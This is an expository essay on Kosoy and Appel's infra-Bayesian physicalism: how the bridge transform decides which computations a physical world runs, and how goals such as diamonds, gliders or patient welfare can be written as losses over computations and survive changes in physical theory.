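Two agents can disagree about which computations are running even if they make the same predictions about the physical world. Suppose one hypothesis is that a lamp is on if and only if a computation C outputs 1, and another is that it is on if and only if C outputs 0. C is certainly running under either hypothesis, so an agent that gives each a probability of 1/2 and transforms them separately will conclude that C is running.

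Another agent might have a single hypothesis, that the lamp's wiring is random. This agent also expects the lamp to be on with probability 1/2, whatever C's output is. But the two distributions now overlap completely, so C may be unrealized. Kosoy and Appel note that mixing hypotheses loses information in this way unless the physical state includes which hypothesis is true. Adding a description of the wiring to the physical state would solve the problem here, but the agent doesn't need one to make its predictions about the lamp.

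### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers have long debated what makes a physical object perform a computation. On the simplest account, an object performs a computation if someone can match its physical states to the computation's states so that the two sequences correspond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) shows that even a rock warming in the morning sun meets this condition. Its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 "0" and label T+1 and T+3 "1", the rock goes through the sequence 0101, like a NOT gate whose output returns as its input.

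In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them). He reasoned that such a system is never in exactly the same total state twice. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B for seven minutes. An observer can divide seven minutes of a rock's history into one-minute stages and call stages 1, 3, 5 and 7 "A" and the others "B". The same method works for any other sequence of states.

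If the same were true of programs, every universe would run every program whatever the agent did, so a goal about which programs run would be useless.

One reply is that a computation also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If the rock were at temperature T in the evening, it would cool instead of warming, so it isn't a NOT gate. Chalmers makes this reply in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) but finds it insufficient. A rock that contains a clock and a dial can still implement any automaton that takes no input. The clock moves reliably from state to state, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a new sequence of clock states, which the observer can match to a run of the automaton that never happened.

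Automata with inputs cause a similar problem. One machine might output 0 whatever its input, while another tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. Chalmers shows that the first machine implements the second if it also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. The solution in the paper is to use automata whose states have many parts, and to require each part to correspond to a separate region of the physical system.

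The bridge transform compares the probabilities of physical states under different outputs of a program. Renaming the states doesn't change how much these distributions overlap, so the trick of labeling a rock's states as a program's states doesn't work. For example, suppose program A checks whether a certain large number is prime. On any ordinary view of physics, the rock warms in the same way whatever A outputs. The distributions therefore overlap completely, and the rock gives the agent no reason to think that the universe runs A.

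The transform can also distinguish the lazy machine from the prime tester. If the number had not been prime, the prime tester's memory would have gone through different states, but a record of inputs would have been the same. Only the prime tester runs A, if the physical state space includes the machines' internal states.

Other results are less intuitive. Chalmers worries that a giant lookup table, which lists the right response to every series of inputs, might implement the same automaton as a person. The bridge transform has the same difficulty. If different numbers had been prime, a correct printed table of primes would have contained different entries. A universe with such a table therefore realizes the programs that test those numbers, even though paper doesn't calculate anything. The transform depends only on programs' outputs, so a designer who cares about the steps of a calculation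 has to treat those steps as outputs of further programs. This matters for C because a doctor might be able to predict that a patient will be well without simulating the patient's day.

Some philosophers reject any appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers by arguing that, over a limited period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton passes through on one particular run. This claim is weaker than Putnam's. Chalmers also mentions Tim Maudlin's worry that it is hard to see how cutting a connection in an idle part of a brain could change the person's experience, since the cut changes what the brain would do in other circumstances but not what it is doing now.

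Maudlin's worry applies to the bridge transform too. Cutting an idle connection in a computer could change which programs the computer counts as running, even if every circuit that was active stays active. A designer can still build a goal on this criterion, but if the goal is meant to protect people's experiences, the designer needs a reason to think those experiences depend on what would have happened if the computer's circumstances had been different.

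### Choosing between connections

Putnam's objection can still arise in another form, because the definition allows a hypothesis in which the rock does depend on program A. Suppose A's actual output is 1, and the hypothesis is that the rock warms normally if A outputs 1 but glows blue if A outputs 0. Since A never outputs 0, this hypothesis agrees with ordinary physics about everything that actually happens, and watching the rock can't refute it. But under this hypothesis the universe counts as running A, because the rock would look different if A's output were different.

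Kosoy's answer is a simplicity prior. The agent starts with hypotheses that together cover every possible connection between programs and physics, including no connection, and gives more weight to simpler ones. The designer therefore doesn't need to specify which physical situations count as which programs. A hypothesis that includes the rule about the blue rock is longer, so the agent gives it far less weight than ordinary physics. The agent still considers it possible that the rock runs A, but this possibility contributes very little to its loss.

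Simplicity can favour a hypothesis that connects a working computer to the programs it runs. Suppose a computer has displayed the correct one-bit outputs of 1,000 different programs. A short rule saying that the screen shows the output of whatever program someone types in predicts all 1,000 bits. A hypothesis that treats the screen as a series of fair coin flips gives the same sequence a probability of $2^{-1000}$.

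However, a hypothesis could also predict the screen by describing the computer's circuits in full, without referring to y. The screen would then be the same for every computational universe, so the overlap would be complete and all 1,000 programs could be unrealized. The prior has to give this hypothesis less weight than one that connects the screen to the programs, although both predict the same screen.

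Kosoy told Filan that the theory won't work without connections between programs and physics, and that the agent should learn them from evidence. But Kosoy and Appel had not explicitly defined the simplicity prior. Kosoy suggested adapting the one AIXI uses by giving its programs access to an oracle, whose answers would be the source of Knightian uncertainty. Without a definition, it is hard to check that, under the theory, ordinary computers run the programs people think they run.

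### Are manifest facts objective?

The transform starts from Θ, an agent's beliefs, so changing those beliefs can change which computations count as running. Suppose the computer is unplugged, but the agent has become certain that C outputs 1. Θ then no longer contains the pair (0, dark). Kosoy and Appel prove that α can contain only computational universes that Θ allows for the given physical state, so α must be {1}, and the universe now counts as running C. If the agent's loss is 0 when the universe runs C with output 1, and 1 otherwise, its worst-case loss falls from 1 to 0, even though the computer is still unplugged.

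Kosoy and Appel themselves ask whether there is an objective fact about which computations the universe runs, given that a hypothesis seems to be only an agent's subjective knowledge.

They tentatively reply that an agent is part of the physical universe. If it has learned that C outputs 1, the state of its memory depends on this fact, so the fact really is manifest. A second agent that knows the first is a rational physicalist should agree, because it can reason that if the first agent comes to believe the hypothesis, the fact is manifest in the first agent's memory.

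This reply works best if the agent reached its belief through a process that would have produced a different belief had C's output been different. It doesn't help if the belief is false. An agent that wrongly believed that C outputs 1 would count the universe as running C with that output, but an agent that knew C's actual output wouldn't. The reply is also less convincing when a designer builds a hypothesis that rules out 0 into the agent's prior. The agent's code then contains that assumption, but might have contained it even if C's output had been 0.

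People and AIs need to agree about manifest facts, so an agreement theorem of the kind Kosoy conjectured would help. An AI could have the same loss function as a nurse and still choose differently if the two disagreed about whether the universe was running C. Kosoy and Appel also hope that such a result would help rule out the attacks by simulators in other universes, since the AI shouldn't accept a hypothesis that would be irrational for its user to accept.

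### How many copies?

The transform determines whether a program is running, but not how many times. If one screen shows the output of C, α contains only universes in which C has that output. Adding a second screen with the same output doesn't change α, so it doesn't change the loss, which depends only on y and α.

Kosoy thinks that the number of copies isn't well-defined. If two servers in different rooms run the same AI, there seem to be two copies, and moving the servers into the same room shouldn't change this. But if a single computer calculates every byte twice to protect against errors caused by cosmic rays, it is unclear whether it runs two copies or one. Using thicker wires raises the same question, because someone could think of a thick wire as two thin ones side by side. Kosoy told Filan that it's really unclear how to draw the boundary in general.

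Extra copies can still matter by making it more likely that at least one works. Suppose each server crashes with probability 1/2 and shows a blank screen, and otherwise shows C's output. With one server, the two distributions overlap only when the screen is blank, so C is unrealized with probability at most 0.5. With two independent servers, they overlap only when both screens are blank, so the bound falls to 0.25. Once one server is certain to work, adding more makes no difference.

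Copies of a program that receive different inputs are different computations. A universe might run an agent's program with both the input "red room" and the input "green room", and a loss function can treat these as two experiences. Changing a single digit of the input is enough to make a new computation, so a designer who wanted to count people would have to decide whether two simulations that differed by one digit should count as two people.

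This settles one of the questions that Wei Dai thought people would face if minds could be copied. A million exact copies of a person, all with the same experiences, count as one. Everyday values may not give a definite answer, but someone who thinks a million suffering copies are worse than one would say this answer is wrong. Kosoy allows that copies could matter indirectly if they were involved together in a larger computation.

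### A plausible guess

One critic in a forum discussion with Kosoy accepted that infra-Bayesian physicalism gives consistent answers to many philosophical questions, but called it only a plausible guess. The formalism could answer questions such as whether logic or physics comes first, and whether people switch to a different algorithm when they drink alcohol, but the critic didn't see how to reach those answers from ordinary intuitions about when a physical process reflects a logical procedure. The critic also wasn't convinced that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs as well as a physical state.

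In the alcohol question, if someone specifies one program for the sober person and another for the drunk one, the bridge transform can determine whether the universe runs either. It doesn't explain why those would be the right programs or which of them the person should care about, and that explanation is what the critic was missing.

Kosoy replied that somebody else would have to write the kind of explanation the critic wanted. Kosoy judges a philosophical claim by whether it leads to an elegant, coherent mathematical theory that meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-supported theories. If the theory fails to meet a compelling requirement, Kosoy wants to know whether any theory could. Kosoy also considers explaining people's intuitions useful evidence, but noisy, because human minds are messy and their intuitions vary. This is a reasonable way to assess a theory of agents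 in general. It is less reassuring when the goal is supposed to capture what particular people value, because their intuitions are then a large part of what the designer has to get right.

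## Writing physical goals as goals about computations

Few people care about programs for their own sake. A designer who wants diamonds or healthy patients has to turn that goal into a loss L(y, α) on program outputs and manifest facts. Kosoy and Appel choose a theory that defines the valued thing, then have the agent value running programs that simulate that theory with plenty of the valued thing in it. They give exact definitions for cellular automata and for worlds with hidden states, and a rougher account for diamonds and people.

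### Counting gliders

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change state by the same rule at each step. In Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

A cell's next state depends on the 3 × 3 square around it. Its state after two steps depends on a 5 × 5 square, and its state after t steps depends on a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells. For each t, Kosoy and Appel use a program $T_t$ that takes the contents of such a square and outputs the central cell's state after t steps.

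The designer begins with an ordinary loss function L(g), which assigns a number to every complete history g of the grid. No physical computer runs a complete history, which covers an infinite grid for all time, so Kosoy and Appel evaluate finite pieces of history. A piece (C, h) consists of a finite set C of cells at particular times and a function h that gives each of them a state. It is admissible if it meets two conditions:

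- If C contains a cell at one time, it also contains every earlier cell that could have affected it.
- In every computational universe in α, the programs $T_t$ produce the later states in h from the earlier ones.

If $Z_\alpha$ is the set of admissible pieces, the agent's loss is

$$L_{phys}(y, \alpha) = \min_{(C,h) \in Z_\alpha} \; \max_{g:\; g|_C = h} L(g)$$

The maximum runs over all complete histories g that match the piece, so whatever the piece leaves open counts as the worst case. The minimum then selects the piece with the best guaranteed result. Since y doesn't appear on the right-hand side, this loss depends only on which facts are manifest.

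For example, suppose the grid has 20 × 20 cells, its opposite edges are joined, and L(g) = 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of gliders on the grid at step 10. A laptop has run the game twice and displayed every step, once from a start with one glider and once from a start with three. The physical world then determines ten steps of each game, and the admissible pieces include these:

| Piece of history | Gliders guaranteed at step 10 | Loss under the worst continuation |
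|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 0 | 1 |
| The game with one glider | 1 | 0.5 |
| The game with three gliders | 3 | 0.25 |

The agent's loss is the smallest of these, 0.25. If the laptop had crashed at step 6 of the three-glider game, the worst continuation of that game would have no gliders at step 10, and the loss would be 0.5. The empty piece meets both conditions for any α, so the loss is defined even in a universe that runs no relevant computations.

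Because C has to include the cells at every earlier step, the physical world has to determine the whole game, not just its result. This partly solves the problem of lookup tables. A printed table of starting and final grids wouldn't count as running the game, because it doesn't determine the steps between them, but a table that listed every step would still count.

Because the loss is a minimum, it can't rise when the universe realizes more programs, as the monotonicity principle requires. Kosoy has said that a sum over programs would also be possible, but that the minimum seemed less extreme. With the minimum, a hundred different games with three gliders are no better than one, so the agent does best by putting all its resources into making one game as good as possible. Kosoy and Appel define the loss of a selfish agent similarly, using the histories on which the universe runs the agent's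 own program.

### How the agent can succeed too easily

The glider example works only because of details in the choice of L and the grid. These details follow from the definition, though Kosoy and Appel don't discuss them.

The loss L counts gliders at step 10 because no program has to produce the cells at step 0. A piece that contains only these starting cells automatically meets both conditions. If L counted gliders at step 0, a grid full of gliders would therefore be admissible in every universe, and the agent would have nothing to do.

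The grid is small because on Kosoy and Appel's infinite grid, an agent could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by running the game for just one glider. The program $T_t$ receives the pattern around a cell but not the cell's position, so the outputs for one glider also confirm an identical glider anywhere else on the grid. A piece of history with a thousand such gliders, spaced far enough apart not to affect one another, is therefore admissible too. Its loss is 1/1001, and histories with more gliders have even lower losses. This fits Kosoy's view that the number of copies isn't well-defined, but the designer wanted many gliders.

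On the 20 × 20 grid, the square of cells that affects a cell ten steps later is 21 cells wide, so it covers the whole grid. A start with three gliders is therefore a different input from a start with one, and the universe has to run it separately. A designer who wants to keep the infinite grid could value something that can't be assembled from separate pieces, such as a large pattern whose parts interact.

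An agent can also succeed too easily by knowing too much, because the universe always counts as running a program if the agent is certain of the program's output. The rule of the Game of Life is only a table of 2⁹ = 512 entries, one for each way of filling a 3 × 3 square. If a hypothesis includes this table and the fact that a long game is a sequence of single steps, it determines the output of every $T_t$ on every input, so all the universes in α agree about every possible game. Every game that obeys the rule is then admissible, and the loss is as low as possible whatever the agent does.

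If the agent also has other hypotheses, this one adds the same amount to the loss of every policy, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. Those depend on the hypotheses that leave the outcomes of long games open. An agent with limited computing power can reasonably have such hypotheses, but the goal affects its behaviour only if the prior contains them, and Kosoy and Appel haven't yet defined the prior.

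### States the agent doesn't observe

The Game of Life loss doesn't involve the agent's actions or observations. Kosoy and Appel give another construction for an agent that acts in a world whose state it can't see. The designer specifies a set of states, an observation rule E that gives the observation for each state, and a transition program T. T takes the current state s, the agent's action a and an input b, called nature's action, and outputs the next state. Nature's action covers whatever the designer's theory leaves undetermined.

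A history of states, actions and observations is admissible if:

- the universe runs the agent's program on the actions and observations in the history;
- each observation is the one that E gives for the accompanying state;
- in every computational universe in α, T produces each state from the one before it.

The loss is again the loss of the best admissible history under its worst continuation. In a variant, T doesn't take the agent's action as an input, so the agent influences the outcome only because its beliefs connect its own program's outputs with T's.

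This construction can express a goal that a function of observations and actions can't. For the nursing robot, E would give the observation "calm" for both "well" and "sedated", but L could assign a loss of 0 to "well" and 1 to "sedated". The robot would then have a reason to cure the patient rather than sedate them.

However, this works only if T is hard to predict. Suppose the robot gives a sedative to a distressed patient, who becomes calm. In one history the drug sedated the patient, and in another the patient happened to recover at that moment. Nature's action differs between the two, but the observations are the same. If T is a short table that the robot has memorized, the universe counts as running every entry in it, so both histories are admissible. The minimum selects the history with the recovery, so the loss is 0, the same as if the robot had cured the patient. With such a T, the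 robot would in effect act as if the most favorable explanation of its observations were true.

The robot can't do this if T is a detailed patient simulation whose results it can't foresee. A world in which the drug sedated the patient determines the simulation's output for that case, but may not determine its output for a spontaneous recovery. If it doesn't, only the history with the sedated patient is admissible, and the loss is 1. A designer who simplified the theory of patients to make it easier to check could therefore make the goal less faithful.

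### Diamonds

To turn the diamond maximizer's goal into a goal about computations, Kosoy and Appel treat a theory of physics as something like a cellular automaton, with states and a rule for how they change. The designer first picks a theory in which "diamond" has a definition. The definition could refer to diamond's physical or chemical properties in classical physics, or to its molecular structure in nonrelativistic quantum mechanics. These two definitions could agree in our universe and disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition.

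The designer then writes a loss function over the histories of the chosen theory, assigning lower loss to histories with more diamond. A history counts as real when the universe runs the program that simulates the theory from the corresponding starting state. The agent's loss is the lowest loss among the real histories. Kosoy described a paperclip maximizer to Filan in the same terms. It has a model of physics in which paperclips can be defined, and it wants the universe to run computations that simulate a world with many paperclips, valuing a simulated paperclip as much as any other.

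Unlike AIXI-atomic, a physicalist agent with a classical definition of diamond can believe any theory of physics that fits the evidence, because the classical theory appears only in its loss function. After it adopts quantum physics, it can keep its definition of diamond, but it has to determine whether a quantum world runs the classical simulations.

### People

Kosoy and Appel think human preferences are not substantially different from a preference for diamonds. Most of what people value is defined in terms of people and their interactions, so Kosoy and Appel suggest that a formal loss function could use a "theory of people" implicit in the human brain. This theory would take the place of classical physics in the diamond maximizer's goal. Its states would describe people and their relationships, and its transition program would compute how people respond to events and to one another.

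Kosoy told Filan that an agent could care about programs that represent individual people, or about a program that represents a whole society, including the interactions between its members. Caring about a society would make it harder to satisfy the goal with pasted copies. If the loss depended only on how many people were happy, an agent that had run one happy life could paste copies of it into a history of a million happy lives, as with the gliders. A million people who talk, trade and marry can't be assembled from separate lives, because each person's life affects the others'.

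Nobody has written down the theory of people that Kosoy and Appel have in mind, and extracting it from a brain is a large part of Wentworth's pointers problem. But their approach does change what happens when part of the theory corresponds to nothing in the world, as in Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If the person's theory specifies how ghosts behave, the goal is at least defined, and a computer can satisfy it by simulating happy ghosts. This would probably not comfort someone worried about a dead relative.

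### When the theory involves chance

Kosoy and Appel are not sure how to handle a stochastic defining theory, in which one state can lead to several others with different probabilities. A program in their framework has a single output for each input, so a transition program can't pick the next state at random. They list the extension to such theories as future work.

One way around this is to make the random bits part of the input. One example of a computation in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* is how a particular version of ChatGPT would answer a question if all its random bits were zeros. In a theory of physics, the bits could be nature's actions. Kosoy and Appel already use Knightian uncertainty for incomplete theories, in which the state and the rule don't determine what happens next. A stochastic theory would lose its probabilities and become an incomplete one.

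They don't propose this, and it solves only part of the problem. It gives the loss a definite value, but the theory's probabilities no longer affect that value. Suppose that, under the theory, pressing a lump of carbon produces diamond with probability 1% and graphite otherwise, and that the loss is 0 for diamond and 1 for graphite. If the agent presses a real lump and the world contains a record of the random bits, its expected loss is 0.99. But the agent could also simulate the press on a computer and type in the bits that lead to diamond. Its loss would then be 0, even if the theory's probability of diamond were one in a billion.

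Real processes may also fail to count if they leave no record of the random bits. Suppose the theory uses one random bit, where 1 leads to diamond and 0 leads to graphite, but the agent doesn't know which does which. Each bit is equally likely, and the only trace of it is the resulting carbon. If diamond appears, we can infer from the physical world that at least one of the two bits leads to diamond, but not which one. A computational universe with the two outputs swapped would produce diamond just as often, so it can pass the bridge transform's substitution test and belong to α. The universes in α then differ on the output of both runs of the program, so neither run is realized. The agent goes by the worst case, in which making a real diamond has not lowered its loss.

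Both problems favour simulation over real diamonds. A computer can record every bit, and the agent can choose the bits.

### When the theory is only approximately true

A deterministic theory also causes trouble if the world doesn't follow it exactly. Suppose the designer defined diamond in classical physics. The classical program predicts that an atom at position 0.80 will move to 0.40, but the real atom moves to 0.41. If the agent knows that classical predictions for atoms like this one are always within 0.01 of the real position, it can infer from the atom's arrival at 0.41 only that the program's output is between 0.40 and 0.42.

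The universes in α therefore contain different outputs for the program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* allows this kind of partial realization when a computation has more than two possible results. But Kosoy and Appel's loss functions require every universe in α to agree on the exact next state, so partial realization does not lower the agent's loss.

If this is true of every real lump of carbon, the agent's loss doesn't depend on how much real diamond there is. The goal is still defined and still gives each policy one value. The agent can also still affect its loss, because a digital computer can run the classical program exactly. It would leave the carbon in the ground and simulate the largest diamond it could. This is uncomfortably close to what AIXI-atomic does, since both agents end up pursuing diamonds in a classical world that their designers don't live in.

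Nature's actions can help here too, and they help more with approximate theories than with stochastic ones. The designer can let nature's action be a proposed next state. The transition program accepts the proposal if it is within 0.02 of the classical prediction, and otherwise outputs the prediction. In the example, the prediction is between 0.40 and 0.42 in every universe in α, so the program accepts a proposal of 0.41 in all of them. The next state is then 0.41 in every universe, and the history of the real atom is admissible.

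The designer has to choose the tolerance carefully. With a tolerance of 0.005, the theory would rule out the real position in universes where the prediction is 0.40, and the goal would be idle again. With a large tolerance, the theory would permit things that never happen. Even 0.02 per step can add up to a distance of 1 after 50 steps, more than twice as far as the atom moved in the example. A loose theory could allow histories in which a long series of small corrections turns graphite into diamond. Because the loss is that of the best admissible history, the agent could then get credit for diamond that doesn't exist.

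The repair also requires the agent to know that the classical prediction is close to the truth. Otherwise, the agent could learn nothing about the classical program's output from the real atom's position. The agent can partly check whether the prediction is close by running classical and quantum simulations and comparing the results. This is an advantage over a goal defined on physical states, where the agent has nothing comparable to test.

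But to compare the simulations, the agent has to know which quantum states correspond to an atom at position 0.80. That is a map from the new physics to the old one, much like the map ν that Kosoy and Appel wanted to avoid. The map is now part of the agent's beliefs about how the outputs of different programs are related, rather than part of its goal. If those beliefs are wrong or missing, real diamonds may not lower the loss, even though the loss function still has the same domain.

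## What happens to the goal when the physics is refined

A physicalist agent's world model can change by replacement or by refinement. In a replacement, the new theory describes the world with different states, and nothing links them to the old ones. In a refinement, the new states add detail, so each new state determines one old state. For example, a description in terms of atoms refines a description in terms of furniture if the two agree about everything the furniture does. The loss function L(y, α) has the same domain in both cases, so the goal stays defined. But the loss of each policy can change, and so can the agent's choice between policies.

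### Replacing one theory with another

The agent treats the old and new theories as separate hypotheses. Because it averages their results only after transforming each one, the loss of a policy is also an average:

$$L_{pol}(\pi) = \sum_i \zeta(i)\, L_i(\pi)$$

Here ζ(i) is the prior probability of hypothesis i, and $L_i(\pi)$ is the policy's worst-case loss under that hypothesis alone.

Suppose the agent's loss is 1 if the universe doesn't run the patient simulation C, and 0 if it does. The agent can build either a valve computer, which is more reliable under the old theory, or a crystal computer, which is more reliable under the new one. Before building anything, the agent looks at a spectrum, which contains a certain line if and only if the new theory is true.

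| Policy | Old theory (probability 0.9) | New theory (probability 0.1) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always build the valve computer | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Always build the crystal computer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Build the crystal computer only if the line appears | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

The last policy does best. Under the old theory, the universe never runs the agent's program with the line as input, so the agent's plan for that case doesn't affect its loss. An agent that sees the line therefore acts on the new theory. It never has to translate its goal, because it chose the whole policy in advance.

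If someone proposes a theory that wasn't in the prior, the designer has to give it a probability and describe how its states depend on the outputs of programs, but the loss function doesn't change.

Kosoy and Appel also prove that the agent would get the same result by mixing the two hypotheses first and then transforming the mixture, if their state spaces don't overlap. Each state then belongs to only one theory, so mixing doesn't lose information as it did for the lamp with unknown wiring.

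None of this limits how much the losses can change. Under a new theory whose states don't depend on C, every policy would have a loss of 1. The goal would still be defined and determinate, but the agent would have no reason to prefer one policy to another.

### Adding detail to a theory

Kosoy and Appel can guarantee more about refinements. Let t be the map that takes each detailed state in $\Phi_2$ to the coarse state in $\Phi_1$ that contains it, and let Θ be the detailed hypothesis. They prove that

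$$(\text{id}_{\text{el}\Gamma} \times t)_*\, \text{Br}(\Theta) \subseteq \text{Br}\big((\text{id}_\Gamma \times t)_*\,\Theta\big)$$

On the left, the agent applies the bridge transform to the detailed hypothesis and then forgets the detail, while on the right it forgets the detail before applying the transform. Every contribution on the left also appears on the right, so extra detail can only narrow the agent's beliefs about which facts are manifest.

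The substitution test changes the computational universe y and deletes weight according to y and α, so it gives the same result whether the agent forgets the detail before or after the test. Therefore, if a contribution passes the test against the detailed hypothesis, its coarse version passes against the coarse hypothesis.

Removing contributions can't make the worst case any worse, so a refinement never raises the loss of any policy.

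In the earlier example of a lamp that depends on C, the lamp-off and lamp-on distributions for the two outputs overlapped by 0.5, so the worst-case loss for not running C was 0.5. Suppose a closer look reveals a memory cell inside the computer. The old state a (lamp off) splits into a₁ and a₂, and b (lamp on) splits into b₁ and b₂:

| Physical state | If C outputs 0 | If C outputs 1 | Smaller of the two |
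|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (lamp off, cell holds 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ (lamp off, cell holds 1) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| b₁ (lamp on, cell holds 1) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| b₂ (lamp on, cell holds 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The probabilities of a₁ and a₂ add up to the old probabilities of a, and likewise for b, so the agent's predictions about the lamp haven't changed. But the cell almost always records C's output, so the overlap falls to 0.1 and the total variation distance rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The worst-case loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

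A different refinement of the same lamp might not help. Suppose the extra detail is instead the result of the coin toss that decides whether the hospital turns its computer on. On heads the computer is off, and the lamp behaves the same way whatever C outputs. Heads has probability 0.5 under either output, so the overlap and the loss stay at 0.5. The agent can't lower its loss by imagining a helpful refinement, because the prior fixes how much weight each hypothesis gets.

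### Detail that involves no new computation

Some details have nothing to do with any program. Suppose a fly sits on the lamp 25% of the time when it is off and 50% of the time when it is on, whatever C outputs. Adding the fly splits the probabilities for "lamp off", 0.8 and 0.3, into 0.2 and 0.075 with the fly and 0.6 and 0.225 without it. The smaller figures in each pair, 0.075 and 0.225, still add up to 0.3. The corresponding sum for "lamp on" is also unchanged, so the overlap is still 0.5.

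Kosoy and Appel prove a general version of this. Let Ξ describe how the detailed state depends on the coarse one. It may use Knightian uncertainty, but it must not refer to any program's output. If Θ is now the coarse hypothesis,

$$\text{pr}_{\text{el}\Gamma}\,\text{Br}(\Theta) = \text{pr}_{\text{el}\Gamma}\,\text{Br}\big((\text{id}_\Gamma \times \Xi)_*\,\Theta\big)$$

Adding the detail then changes neither the agent's beliefs about y and α nor the loss of any policy. An agent with this kind of goal can learn any amount about flies without changing its mind about what to do.

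### The ranking of policies can still change

A refinement can reverse the agent's preference between two policies by lowering the loss of one more than the loss of the other. Suppose the agent can turn on either the computer with the lamp or a second computer, and the physical state shows which one is on. The worst-case loss is 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the agent prefers the second. When it discovers the memory cell, the worst-case loss of the first falls to 0.1. If it learns nothing new about the second, it now prefers the first.

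In this case the reversal is reasonable, because the agent has learned that the first computer runs C more reliably than it could tell from the lamp. But the ranking also depends on which parts the agent has examined. The second computer might have an even better memory cell, but the agent assumes the worst about that cell until someone examines it.

This gives the agent a reason to investigate. Kosoy told Filan that the agent always looks for refinements to test, because they may help it reduce its loss.

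### Corrections to the old theory

The guarantee assumes that the new theory agrees exactly with the old one about the coarse states. But scientific revisions often correct the old theory as well as add detail to it. Einstein's physics, for example, gives slightly different answers from Newton's even for slow objects.

Kosoy and Appel also show that the bridge transform is continuous if all the sets involved are finite, so a small enough correction to a hypothesis makes only a small change in its transform. For a single program with one bit of output, suppose the new theory, with its extra detail ignored, changes the distribution for each output by a total variation distance of at most 0.01. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two distributions changes by at most 0.02. The correction can therefore add at most 0.02 to the loss for not running C, and the extra detail can only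 reduce that loss.

Continuity fails for infinite state spaces, which most theories of physics use. Suppose a needle points to 0.5 on a scale if C outputs 0 and to 0.5 + 1/n if C outputs 1. The two positions differ for every finite n, so the universe certainly runs C and the loss is 0. In the limit the positions are the same, so C may not be running and the loss jumps to 1. Kosoy and Appel think a weaker property, Scott continuity, still holds in the infinite case, but it allows jumps like this one.

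Random jitter in the needle would remove the jump, because the two distributions would gradually overlap as n grew. A designer who relies on continuity therefore needs to know that the theory limits how finely physical states can record program outputs.

### Why the agent can't rule out a program

Kosoy and Appel's guarantee about refinements is the reason the bridge transform can never show that a program isn't running. Suppose we refine the description of the unplugged computer by adding a hidden chip that stores C's output. Under the refined hypothesis, the universe certainly runs C. If refinements can only narrow the agent's beliefs, the coarse beliefs must already have included the possibility that C was running. The same argument works for any hypothesis and any program, because we can always add a hidden chip that records the program's output without changing the coarse description.

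Kosoy gave Filan a more disturbing example. Even an agent that describes the world in terms of quantum fields can't rule out that something smaller encodes many suffering humans.

Since the agent judges each policy by its worst case, a preference that a program C not run has no effect on its choices. If the loss is 1 when the universe runs C and 0 otherwise, the worst case is always that C is running, so leaving the computer unplugged and turning it on both have a worst-case loss of 1.

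More generally, Kosoy and Appel show that the agent acts as if the designer had replaced L with

$$L_{max}(y, \alpha) = \max_{\alpha' \subseteq \alpha,\; y \in \alpha'} L(y, \alpha')$$

A smaller set α′ means that the physical world determines more facts about programs. The formula therefore gives each situation the highest loss of any situation in which at least the same facts are manifest. For example, suppose one program simulates a happy patient and another a suffering one. The designer wants the first to run and the second not to:

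| Programs the universe runs | Loss the designer wrote | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| Happy patient only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Suffering patient only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent still wants the happy patient's program to run, but it no longer cares whether the suffering patient's program runs too. It also treats a world with neither patient as no better than a world with only the suffering one. The goal is still defined and determinate, but it is not faithful to the original goal.

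Under the monotonicity principle, the losses in the last column never rise when the universe runs more programs. Kosoy and Appel require loss functions to obey this principle because any loss function that violates it has the same effect as one that obeys it. The restriction comes from the agent's beliefs about which programs are running, not from any view about what is good.

### The conservative bridge transform

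*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes this restriction by changing the transform. Ogren, who wrote the paper and credits Kosoy with the mathematics, calls the original version the liberal bridge transform and the new one the conservative bridge transform.

The new version orders contributions. One contribution is above another if we can get from the lower to the higher by moving weight to larger sets α, or by adding weight, without changing y or the physical state. The physical world therefore determines fewer facts about programs in a higher contribution. A contribution is maximal if the liberal transform contains nothing above it.

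The conservative transform takes four steps:

1. Apply the liberal bridge transform to the hypothesis Ξ.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions, and call this set $\Omega_{max}$.
3. Add every contribution that results from the substitutions and deletions in the original test.
4. Add all mixtures of these, their limits, and all smaller contributions.

The third step produces the set

$$\Omega = \{\chi_{\text{el}\Gamma\times\Phi}\,(s \times \text{id})_*\,\omega \;:\; s: \Gamma \to \Gamma,\; \omega \in \Omega_{max}\}$$

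This step keeps the beliefs coherent. If an agent believes that the physical world leaves two outputs of a program open, it must consider each one possible. Ogren proves that the conservative transform always gives coherent beliefs, and that every coherent set of beliefs about y and α is the conservative transform of some hypothesis.

For the unplugged computer, (0, {0, 1}, dark) is above (0, {0}, dark), so the conservative transform keeps only the case where C isn't running. After the transform, an agent that wants C not to run has a loss of 0 if it leaves the computer unplugged and 1 if it turns the computer on. Kosoy informally interprets this to mean that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

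### What the new transform gives up

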